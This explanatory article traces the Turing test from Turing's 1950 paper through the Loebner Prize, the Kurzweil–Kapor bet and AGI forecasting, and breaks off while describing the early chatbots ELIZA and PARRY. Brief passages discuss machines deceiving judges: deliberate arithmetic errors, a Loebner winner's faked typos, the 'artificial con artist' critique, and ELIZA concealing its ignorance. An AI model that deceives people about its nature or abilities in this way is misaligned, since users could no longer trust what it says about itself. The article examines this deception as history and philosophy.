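# Why the Turing test stopped being used as a measure of artificial general intelligence

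## What did Turing propose?

The Turing test is a way of judging a machine by its conversation. A person exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell machine from human. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, described it in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950 and called it the imitation game. For decades many people treated the test as a benchmark for machine intelligence in general, and sponsors based prizes and bets on it.

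The kind of intelligence at issue is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that came after Turing's proposal. Definitions differ in detail, but an AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people can do. Nobody can watch a machine do all of that work, so people look for a proxy, an easily observed sign of something hard to observe. Passing a conversation test became such a proxy. How far Turing intended it to be used this way is less clear than the test's fame suggests.

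### The game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing argues that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he calls absurd, so he quickly replaces the question with a party game.

The game is first played by three people, without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of a judge (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions both, and they answer by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal their sex. The judge must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, so if asked about the length of his hair, he may claim that it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thinks her best strategy is probably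 to tell the truth. She can add "I am the woman, don't listen to him!", but the man can type the same thing.

Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with whether the judge will now decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. Taken literally, this compares two error rates. If judges mistake the man for the woman in four games out of ten, a machine does well if judges are wrong about it roughly as often. The worse men are at pretending to be women, the lower the error rate the machine has to match. Turing gives no figure for how often men succeed.

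Turing is also vague about who plays B. A few pages later, B is "a man" rather than a woman. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) discusses the philosopher Susan Sterrett's argument that Turing described two different tests. The "Original Imitation Game" test keeps the man and woman, while the "Standard" test compares a machine with a human. Sterrett thinks the original would be the better test of intelligence. In his introduction to Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, the philosopher Jack Copeland doubts that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman in particular, because Turing said in 1952 that the machine has to "pretend to be a man". Copeland still keeps the man–woman game as the benchmark for scoring.

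"Turing test" now normally means the standard form of the game, in which a judge must tell a machine from a human. Turing called the judge the "interrogator" and the hidden players "witnesses", and "witness" is still used for both the human and the machine.

### The sample questions

Turing gives four sample questions with answers. The judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying "I never could write poetry." The judge then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Finally, the judge asks whether the witness plays chess. The witness says yes, and the judge describes a position with three pieces left on the board and asks for the next move. After fifteen seconds, the witness answers with a move that gives checkmate.

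In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness does well at only one of the three subjects. A machine that added instantly and correctly would give itself away, and Turing writes later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. To succeed, a machine has to answer as a person would, even when it could give a better answer. Turing acknowledges an objection to this. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because of his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but still imitate a man badly. He calls this objection "a very strong one" and replies only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well.

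Turing's sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess because he wanted the test to include a wide range of subjects. He thought that question and answer could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He wanted to exclude physical abilities and appearance, so witnesses may brag about their strength or looks, but the judge cannot ask for a demonstration.

Turing gives a longer example of how he expected a good judge to behave. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it has felt. In reply, Turing imagines a judge questioning a witness that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The judge asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody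 wants to be compared to one. The judge then brings up Mr Pickwick and Christmas, which is a winter's day, and the witness objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing likens this kind of follow-up questioning to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

Near the end of the paper, Turing hopes that machines will "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which is close to what people now mean by AGI. But how broad the test is depends on the judge, who may ask about the weather instead of poetic meter or chess endgames.

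### The forecast and the "30% rule"

Later in the paper, Turing predicts that in about fifty years it will be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the game so well that an average judge will have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also predicts that by the end of the century people will speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

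Turing believed that by around the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. His criterion, given at the start of the paper, is that judges err as often with a machine as they do with a man and a woman. It sets no time limit or percentage.

A 70% chance of being right is a 30% chance of being wrong, and people later treated that 30% as a pass mark. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game*, reported on a 2008 chatbot contest and found that no machine had achieved "Turing's 30 per cent pass rate". The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (June 2014) stated the rule explicitly, saying that a program passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in a series of five-minute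 keyboard conversations. By this rule, the university declared that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old boy, had passed because it convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human.

The claim that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test drew objections within days. Murray Shanahan, quoted in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, pointed out that Turing never set a 30% boundary and had only predicted what would happen by 2000. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on Harvard's blog network, adds that judges who are right 70% of the time still do much better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the forecast concerns a far easier test than the one Turing had in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the percentage and the time limit can be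 adjusted; Turing fixed them only for his prediction.

The objectors are right about the text, but the 30% reading has some basis in it. Turing writes that the only really satisfactory support for the view he states with the forecast will come from waiting for the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Anyone doing the experiment to check the forecast would naturally use the forecast's numbers. A success would then confirm that Turing had predicted the progress of computing well, not that the machine thinks. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, attributes the rule's popularity to the fact that this version of the game leaves less unspecified than any other in Turing's paper, which made it practical for organisers of public contests.

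### The 1952 broadcast

Turing returned to the test in a BBC radio debate with Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, led the discussion. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January.

The new set-up replaces the lone judge with a jury, and each juror questions a single hidden witness instead of comparing two. The jury must judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness really is a man. For the machine to pass, a "considerable proportion" of the jury "must be taken in by the pretence", which is a vaguer standard than any in the 1950 paper. Proudfoot (2024) writes in *The Turing Test* that Turing saw a risk that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper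 thought. Including some real men is an obvious way to guard against this.

Researchers now use both formats. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human, much as in the 1952 version. In a three-party test, which follows the 1950 paper, the judge talks to a human and a machine and decides which is the human. The usual score in a three-party test is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Judges guessing at random would produce a win rate of 50%. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) suggests that the three-party test may be harder for the machine because judges can compare it with a real person, while judges in a two-party test have only their own idea of how people behave.

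Turing also said that the jury "should not be expert about machines", even though experts would be harder to fool. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) explains this restriction using a report Turing wrote in 1948. In that report, Turing observed that how much intelligence we see in something depends partly on our own state of mind and training, and that once we can explain and predict its behaviour we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". On this view, experts are also biased, because being able to explain a machine's behaviour makes them less inclined to see it as intelligent.

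Turing said that judges could ask "Anything" and that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Diane Proudfoot notes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that when Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", Turing thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance. This need not contradict his 1950 forecast of fifty years, because fooling three judges in ten for five minutes is much easier than withstanding unlimited questioning.

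### Test, definition or thought experiment?

The evidence suggests that Turing did not mean his test as a definition of thinking. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who helped to found the field of AI, called it a "definition" in 1956, and liked it because it was operational, meaning that it told people how to find out whether something thinks. Turing's remark that the new questions "replace" the old one gives their reading some support. But Copeland sets out stronger evidence against it in the introduction to Turing's paper. Turing called the test a "criterion", and said on the radio, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". He also conceded that a thinking machine might do badly on the test. If a machine can think and still fail, passing cannot be what thinking means. At most, passing is enough to show that a machine thinks.

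The case for reading Turing's proposal as a practical test starts with his 1948 report. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) examines a forerunner described there, in which a rather poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of rules that an operator works through by hand. The player may find it hard to tell which. Turing says this is an idealised form of an experiment he had "actually done". In 1950 he calls the imitation game a "test" and an "experiment", and suggests a "telepathy-proof room" in case extrasensory perception spoils the result. His 1952 version, with a jury and repeated trials, looks like another step towards a test that could be run. Yet he never fixed the number of games or the length of a session. He also imagines someone asking why not try the experiment straight away, and replies that the question is whether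 there are "imaginable computers which would do well", not whether present machines would.

That phrase is central to the third reading. Gonçalves counts four line-ups of players in the 1950 paper (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and argues that an experimenter would have settled on one. The physicist Ernst Mach described the method of thought experiments as varying the conditions to see what happens to our expectations. Gonçalves traces the design to arguments in Manchester in 1949. Until then, Turing had preferred chess as the field for machine intelligence, but the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules can be spelled out, and Jefferson held that speech was what set humans apart. Jefferson had also imagined that a real tortoise would find a mechanical one a puzzling companion, and Gonçalves thinks the human rival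 in the game, player B, was Turing's ironic reply. If so, both conversation and player B were concessions to opponents. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as "propaganda" more than philosophy, and recalled Turing giggling as he read parts of it aloud.

Much of this is persuasive as history, but Gonçalves also claims that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specially to pass, which is harder to reconcile with the record. The claim rests mainly on a 1951 talk in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a structure its makers had intended all along. But in 1950 Turing had the machine make arithmetical errors "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator", and in 1952 he allowed tricks. He hoped that human fallibility would come naturally to a machine that learned, and he told readers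 to reconcile that hope with the passage on deliberate errors but did not do so himself. Gonçalves treats Turing's talk of doing the experiment at the end of the century as rhetoric, an image of the day when nobody would find thinking machines strange. That may be partly right, but Turing still seems to have expected somebody to try the experiment.

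## How did the game come to stand for general intelligence?

Turing wanted the judge to be free to ask about almost anything, and the case for treating his game as a measure of general intelligence depends on that freedom. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The judge may ask about any subject and may follow up any answer.
2. A witness who cannot predict the questions needs broad competence to keep answering them as well as a person would.
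3. So if judges cannot tell a machine from a person over many games, the machine has broad competence.

This argument relies on sampling. A judge can't cover the whole of human knowledge in an evening, just as an exam can't cover a whole course. An examiner can still learn a good deal from ten correct answers if the student didn't know which questions would come up, but very little if the student had seen them the night before.

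*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives a related argument as a syllogism. People are intelligent, and their conversation is evidence of it, so anything whose conversation passes for theirs must be intelligent too. *Introduction* (Shieber, 2004), the opening chapter of an anthology on the test, adds that a single game proves nothing, but many games together begin to measure "a disposition or capacity" instead of one lucky performance.

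Unlike the syllogism, which concludes that a machine is intelligent, the numbered steps conclude that it is competent at many things. Turing asked whether machines can think, but a machine might think without being good at much. Anyone who uses the game as a benchmark for general intelligence therefore needs the claim about broad competence.

### Dennett's quick probe

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for that claim in a 1985 chapter, "Can Machines Think?". He called the game a "quick probe", a short, easy check that stands in for one too long to carry out.

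The chapter's example is a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular dish of pike quenelles for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers them all on a random day almost certainly has a lot more, such as other museums and restaurants, and the people and money to keep them going. The visitor can therefore judge the city in a day rather than after years of living there.

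Dennett assumed that nothing could win the game without also being able to perform "indefinitely many other clearly intelligent actions". In one of his sample questions, the judge tells a joke about an Irishman whom a genie grants two wishes. The man asks for a pint of Guinness, finds that the glass refills itself as he drinks, and spends his second wish on another one. The judge asks the contestant to explain the story and say whether anything in it is funny or sad. A good answer draws on knowledge of what wishes are worth, why a second bottomless glass is useless, and what people joke about. A machine could not rely on prewritten answers, because there are far too many questions like this for anyone to answer in advance.

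A quick probe stops working when somebody prepares for it. Dennett imagined the chamber of commerce of a small town hiring some musicians, some athletes and a quenelle chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. The town would then pass as a great city without being any greater than before. Dennett believed that nobody could rig the unrestricted game this way, because there is no short list of things to prepare. Restricted versions could be rigged, and he warned that people overrated existing programs after seeing them do well on narrow topics. In *Turing Tests*, a post to an AI mailing list, Firschein (1986) passed on Dennett's complaint that people had misunderstood and misused the test.

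Dennett was therefore defending a test that nobody had run. His argument assumes that the judge asks hard questions on many subjects, and that the machine's makers have not found an easier way to satisfy the judge than making the machine intelligent.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment with a doctorate in sociology, launched an annual contest in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. Dennett headed the prize committee, whose members included the philosopher W. V. Quine and Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA.

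According to Shieber, a referee at the first contest in November 1991, Loebner required only that a contest be held every year and that each one award a prize. The first paid $1,500 to the program that judges ranked as most human-like, and Loebner reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full Turing test. Under later rules, a program could win $25,000 by passing in text alone, but it had to handle pictures and sound as well to win the $100,000. The contest was to end once somebody won the larger sum. Nobody won either prize, and the last contest took place in 2019.

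The prize had a modest formal aim, "to further the scientific understanding of complex human behavior", but its organisers told the press they were confident that a system would pass within 10 to 20 years. Robert Epstein, who ran the first contest, thought a pass would mark the arrival of a new kind of mind. He wrote that "Thinking computers will be a new race", and asked whether a program that passed should vote or pay taxes.

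Yet the committee knew that no program of 1991 had any chance in an open conversation, so it let each entrant choose a single topic and told judges to talk naturally, "without trickery or guile". Shieber describes the referees trying to work out what this meant by considering whether a judge might say a given sentence to a stranger on a plane. On the topic of Washington, DC, "Are there many marmosets in Washington?" seemed odd, but asking about marmosets in the Washington zoo seemed fine, unless that made it a question about marmosets. One referee wanted to rule such questions out.

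Shieber objects that limiting a conversation to one topic does not give the program a specific task. An engineer can specify and test a task such as withdrawing money from an account, but not a topic such as finance. The program still faces the whole problem of conversation. The limit also removes the judge's freedom to ask about any subject, which was the only reason to think that good answers showed general ability. The organisers dropped the topic limit in 1995, but the yearly award still went to the best entry, however weak the field was.

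Dennett told Shieber, "We won't learn much about AI from the Loebner prize for a long time", though he thought it might teach people something about social psychology. The foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008) describes the contests as an "unintended use" of Turing's idea, but one that Turing would not have regretted.

### Who never accepted it

Some people in AI took passing the test as the aim of their field. A 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg defined AI as the effort to build a system "that can reliably pass the Turing Test". Others had never accepted that aim or had given it up, and the Loebner Prize prompted some of them to explain why.

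Marvin Minsky, an MIT professor and one of the founders of AI, was the rudest critic of the Loebner Prize. Salon (2003) quotes him calling it "obnoxious and stupid" and reports that he offered cash to anyone who could persuade Loebner to abolish it. Loebner joked that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. Minsky was criticizing the contest, which he considered a publicity stunt that did nothing for research. Someone could agree with him and still think that an unrestricted test would show something.

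Blay Whitby, a British philosopher of AI, divides the Turing test's influence into periods in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997), which he first gave as a talk in 1990. In his account, the test inspired AI researchers until 1966, then distracted them from better work until 1973. After that it mainly distracted philosophers, and by 1990 it was only of historical interest. Whitby admits that the dates are somewhat arbitrary, and the last one fits poorly, since Loebner launched his prize that same year.

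Whitby partly blames a change of name for people treating the game as a benchmark. He writes that Turing was "always careful to refer to 'the game'" and that later commentators turned it into a test. This isn't quite right, because Turing also used the word "test" in 1950. But Whitby's main complaint, which doesn't depend on the name, is that people took the game to mean they could build an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence, as long as it fooled someone for a while. He thought this produced "intellectual statues" when people needed tools. He also thought machines would probably never succeed in the imitation game, a prediction that has held up less well than the rest of the paper.

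The fullest attack came from the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, whose *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) calls adherence to Turing's vision "actively harmful" to AI. They treat the game as an experiment and find it badly designed. It succeeds when a judge fails to detect a difference, which could mean that there is no difference or that the judge asked the wrong questions. To tell which, one would need to know the right questions, and that brings back the argument about the nature of intelligence that Turing had hoped to avoid.

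They also object that the game has no fixed standard for passing. When ELIZA appeared, some people found its conversation quite human. By the 1990s, judges at the Loebner contest could spot a machine at the first reply that resembled ELIZA's. The test gets harder as judges learn what machines do, even if the machines are no less intelligent than before.

They also object that the test gives no credit for partial success. A man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would nearly always lose the original game, so near-success looks like failure. They overstate this, because Turing's forecast was a percentage, and the share of judges whom a machine fools can rise by degrees. But the machine's makers can't learn from that share which ability is missing, so it is a poor guide to what they should work on next.

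Most of the paper concerns the goal of winning the game rather than the experiment itself. Hayes and Ford point out that a program has to hide anything it does better than a person, and that one Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and backspaced to correct it. They argue that a field that aimed at winning the game would produce "an artificial con artist" and fail to recognise its own successes. Expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge to one kind of problem, had done well commercially, yet people criticised them as "brittle" because they worked only in their intended domain, a complaint nobody makes about most machines.

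Hayes and Ford compare building AI by imitating people to early attempts at flight. For centuries inventors tried to copy birds, sometimes even including a beak. The Wright brothers succeeded by separating the problems of lift, power and control and solving each by whatever means worked. Aeroplanes still can't land on a branch, and no aircraft would pass a test that required it to be indistinguishable from a bird. The analogy is a good argument against imitation as a research method, but a weaker one against the test as a sign of general ability, because people want aeroplanes for a few purposes, whereas whoever asks about AGI wants to know whether a machine can do nearly everything.

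### What working researchers measured

While philosophers and prize committees argued about the test, language researchers were already measuring progress in other ways. Shieber lists some of their tasks, such as answering typed requests to a database or transcribing a spoken request to transfer funds. Researchers scored these tasks without asking anyone whether the system seemed human. Two common measures were precision, the share of returned items that were correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the system returned. Researchers could also make a task slightly harder each time systems improved.

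Shieber thinks that adjustability makes a technological goal useful. The Kremer Prize of 1959 offered £5,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977. The goal was clear and just beyond what engineers could do. Shieber contrasts it with an imaginary prize founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, and awarded every year for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner jumps with springs on his shoes. Because the next contest is only a year away, everyone else builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the committee announces that flight has made little progress.

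Shieber concedes that narrow tests had a similar fault. At the Message Understanding Conferences, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, entrants moved towards spotting keywords and filling in templates because those tricks scored well on the restricted task. Shieber concluded that a behavioural test of intelligence was, for the time being, either too hard for a prize or too easy to pass with tricks, and proposed that a committee reward promising discoveries instead.

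Loebner answered the story of the springs in a reply that a chatbot site later reposted as *why a loebner prize*. He argued that holding the contest every year without fail gave people time to plan long-term work, and that the weakness of the early winners would encourage others to enter. But the number of entries fell from six to three in the second year.

The defenders' better argument was that the game set a goal without prescribing a method. In the early 1990s researchers disagreed about whether a language program should work from explicit rules about meaning or from statistics over large collections of text. The game can be used to test either kind of program, and it needed no new rules decades later with the arrival of large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, Harnad (1992) likewise defends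 indistinguishability from a person as "a scientific criterion".

Hayes and Ford had considered a version of this defence, in which the test spurs progress as the goal of reaching the moon did. They replied that the test led the field of AI to reject its own achievements. They did not object to leaving the method open. On machine translation, they advised trying whatever works, and they praised the Wright brothers for the same attitude. But the Kremer Prize also left the method open, as does any test that scores only results. The defence is a good argument for having a goal that leaves the method open, but it gives little reason to choose imitation as that goal.

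### A new name for the goal

The people in these arguments spoke of thinking, intelligence or human-level intelligence, and none of them used the term AGI. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but it did not catch on then. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a title for a book, which came out in 2007. Goertzel and others adopted the term to distinguish their goal from building programs for one kind of task.

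Calling the Turing test a proxy for AGI therefore partly reads a newer idea into it, though Turing did hope for machines that could compete with people in every intellectual field, and Dennett's argument was about breadth. By the 2020s the link was standard. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists the Turing test first among the categories of AGI definition that a 2023 Google DeepMind survey found in the literature.

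### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor stated the old reading of the test most precisely in 2002, when they made a bet on it. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), which the non-profit Long Now Foundation administers, Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bets that one will. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

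Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece. That makes eight hours for each judge and 24 hours in all. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

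The ranking makes it harder for the computer to pass because judges gave it the benefit of the doubt. If two judges decided that all four candidates were probably human but still ranked the computer last, it would fail.

Two hours is 24 times as long as the five minutes in Turing's forecast, so these rules come much closer to the searching examination that Dennett had in mind. They also treat the test as a benchmark, stating that a computer has "demonstrated human-level intelligence" if judges cannot reliably identify it. The parties may amend any rule that conflicts with Turing's "intent" of detecting such intelligence, though Turing never stated his intent in those words.

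As of December 2026, the bet appears to be still open. Language models' results in shorter tests don't settle it, because somebody has to call for a session under the bet's rules and, before the final one in 2029, pay for it. Forecasters have leaned towards Kurzweil. In September 2025, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the prediction-pooling site Metaculus, stood at 85% for a pass on the bet's terms.

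### Forecasting questions

People who forecast AI need an event that others can verify, and a long Turing test seemed to be one. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, defined the arrival of AGI as the first system able to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to expose the machine. The human rival had to be in the top 5% of people and have access to experts on various topics. A machine could easily match an average person on most specialist subjects, so the stronger rival is an attempt to make the test measure breadth. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market, also dates the arrival of AGI by a Turing test alone and suggests the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet as a possible standard.

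Metaculus's criteria for "general AI", as Longterm Wiki reproduces them, go beyond conversation. They include a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, but the system must also have general robotic abilities and meet further conditions, such as competence at answering questions in many fields. The robotics requirement adds physical skill, which Turing deliberately left out. The question-answering requirement is more significant, because it would be unnecessary if passing a long conversation test guaranteed broad competence.

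Metaculus' estimate for *When will the first general AI system be devised* moved from February 2033 in June 2026 to 15 April 2030 in early December. Its estimate for a companion question about "weakly general" AI moved from June 2028 to September 2027 over the summer or early autumn.

One of the weaker version's four conditions is passing a test equivalent to the one for the Loebner Prize's $25,000 silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, argues that this is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to catch the machine out. But the organisers had already stopped running the contest, so anyone who wants to settle the question has to find or stage an equivalent. Metaculus resolved a separate question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, as "Ambiguous".

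## What did the early chatbots pass?

ELIZA in the 1960s, PARRY in the 1970s and Eugene Goostman in 2014 fooled people under much easier conditions than the two-hour hostile interviews that forecasters now ask for, though people often say that all three passed the Turing test. ELIZA's users were told to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist. PARRY's judges read transcripts and could not ask questions. Eugene Goostman's judges could ask anything for five minutes, and the program failed to convince two thirds of them. No early chatbot left judges unable to tell it from a person in a three-party test with free questioning.

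### From keyword to reply

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls ELIZA the first chatbot because earlier language programs could string sentences together, but nobody had built one specifically to talk with people. The user typed a sentence or two at a typewriter linked to a shared computer and waited for a typed reply.

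ELIZA takes its rules for conversation from a script, a separate list of keywords and patterns that users could rewrite. By 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who turned patients' own statements back to them. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program builds a reply in three steps:

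1. It looks up each word of the sentence in a list of keywords, swapping "my" for "your" and "me" for "you" as it goes. Keywords can have a rank, and the one with the highest rank decides which rules apply.
2. It tries that keyword's decomposition rules in order. Each rule is a pattern that cuts a matching sentence into numbered parts.
3. It takes a reassembly rule, which is a template for the reply, and copies one or more of the parts into it.

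Suppose the user types "My mother takes care of me." The swaps turn this into "your mother takes care of you", and "my" is the keyword with the highest rank. Its first decomposition rule is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0). Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY stands for any word that the script labels as a relative. The rule fits the sentence and cuts it up like this:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
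|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | any words | "your" | any words | a relative | any words |
| Sentence | (none) | your | (none) | mother | takes care of you |

One of the reassembly rules is WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5. ELIZA replaces the number with part 5 and types "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU".

This looks like the reply of someone who has been listening, but the same two rules would have answered "My mother died last year" with "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY DIED LAST YEAR".

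The decomposition rule has four templates, and ELIZA uses them in turn to avoid repeating itself. In the sample conversation Weizenbaum printed, four of ELIZA's remarks about the user's parents follow these four templates in order.

If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark such as "PLEASE GO ON" or draws a reply from its memory. When "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, the program also stores a reworded copy for later. Near the start of the sample conversation, the user says, "my boyfriend made me come here." Much later she says that her father is afraid of everybody, and then types the single word "Bullies." ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. It had stored the earlier sentence because it contained "my", and used it now because "bullies" was not on its keyword list. A reader might nevertheless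 take the question for a therapist's insight, linking a frightened father to a domineering boyfriend.

That list was short. The largest that Weizenbaum had tried by then held about 50 keywords.

### Why ELIZA plays a therapist

Weizenbaum thought the psychiatric interview was one of the few kinds of conversation in which a program could know almost nothing about the world without the other person minding. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Humphrys, a computer scientist who wrote his own version of ELIZA as a student in Dublin in 1987, similarly says that this kind of therapist can sound sympathetic and ask bland questions without engaging with the details of anyone's problem.

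The user therefore supplies most of the meaning in the conversation. Weizenbaum observed that people assume whoever they are talking to has background knowledge and can reason. When the replies turn odd, they keep this belief by inventing more complicated explanations, and they give it up only when the explanations become too far-fetched.

Users also had to cooperate. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) describes telling people before their first session to imagine they had a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of that role. When they did step out of it, the program's replies deteriorated very quickly.

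A judge in the imitation game has every reason to ask about things outside the psychiatric interview that ELIZA's DOCTOR script imitates. Turing's sample sum, "Add 34957 to 70764", contains none of the script's keywords, so one possible reply is "DO YOU FEEL STRONGLY ABOUT DISCUSSING SUCH THINGS".

### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum reported that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and he called this "a striking form of Turing's test". But he gave no numbers, and he asked what experimental design would make such a test rigorous. He suggested telling people that a human at another typewriter was answering them, then gradually making the program worse until they stopped believing it. In 1966 he had not run this experiment and had only observed people whom he had asked to play along.

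In Joseph Weizenbaum's best-known anecdote about ELIZA, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room.

This tendency to credit a simple program with understanding because its replies look human became known as the ELIZA effect. The secretary's case shows that it can affect people strongly even when they know they are talking to a program. She would have identified ELIZA correctly in a two-party test, but she still wanted privacy. This is one reason why stories about ELIZA's users are poor evidence of how it would have done with a judge.

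Other reactions bothered Weizenbaum more. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, the University of St Andrews' lecture notes on his 1976 book, lists three that shocked him: people wanted private conversations with ELIZA, therapists proposed automated therapy, and some believed the program had solved the problem of understanding language. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that even very short exposure to such a program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2026).

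Weizenbaum had tried to prevent this from the start. His 1966 paper opens by saying that a program's "magic crumbles away" once somebody explains it, and that the observer then thinks "I could have written that" and moves it to a shelf of curiosities. He said he wanted to change readers' minds about ELIZA in this way. Turing had noticed this effect of explanation in 1948. On its own, though, it is a weak argument against ELIZA, because a full explanation of a human brain might also leave nothing that looked like magic.

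Weizenbaum's stronger argument is that keeping a conversation going doesn't show understanding. Every teacher should know, he wrote, that the crucial test is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear. ELIZA can't do this because it discards nearly everything the user types. If a man mentions that he isn't married and later talks about his wife, a better program would infer that he may be widowed or divorced, but ELIZA cannot connect the two statements.

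He also saw that hiding ignorance and reducing it are opposite aims. A program meant to learn from people has to reveal what it has misunderstood so that they can correct it, whereas one of ELIZA's main objectives was to conceal how little it understood. Concealment helps a program in the imitation game, since one that keeps admitting confusion reveals that it is a machine.

Weizenbaum objected to seeing ELIZA as intelligent, but he did not argue that machines could never understand anything. In 1967 he wrote that people don't fully understand one another either, and that understanding only has to be good enough for some purpose.

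### PARRY

Weizenbaum thought that machines should stay out of therapy altogether. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby disagreed, answering that treatment by a machine was surely better than no help at all, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*. But Colby's best-known program, PARRY, imitates a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. He and others developed it at Stanford in the early 1970s.

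Unlike ELIZA, PARRY has something like a mood. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients*, describe three variables for fear, anger and mistrust. Their theory was that a paranoid person checks every remark for signs of ill will before doing anything else, so the program first sorts what the interviewer types into malevolent, benevolent or neutral:

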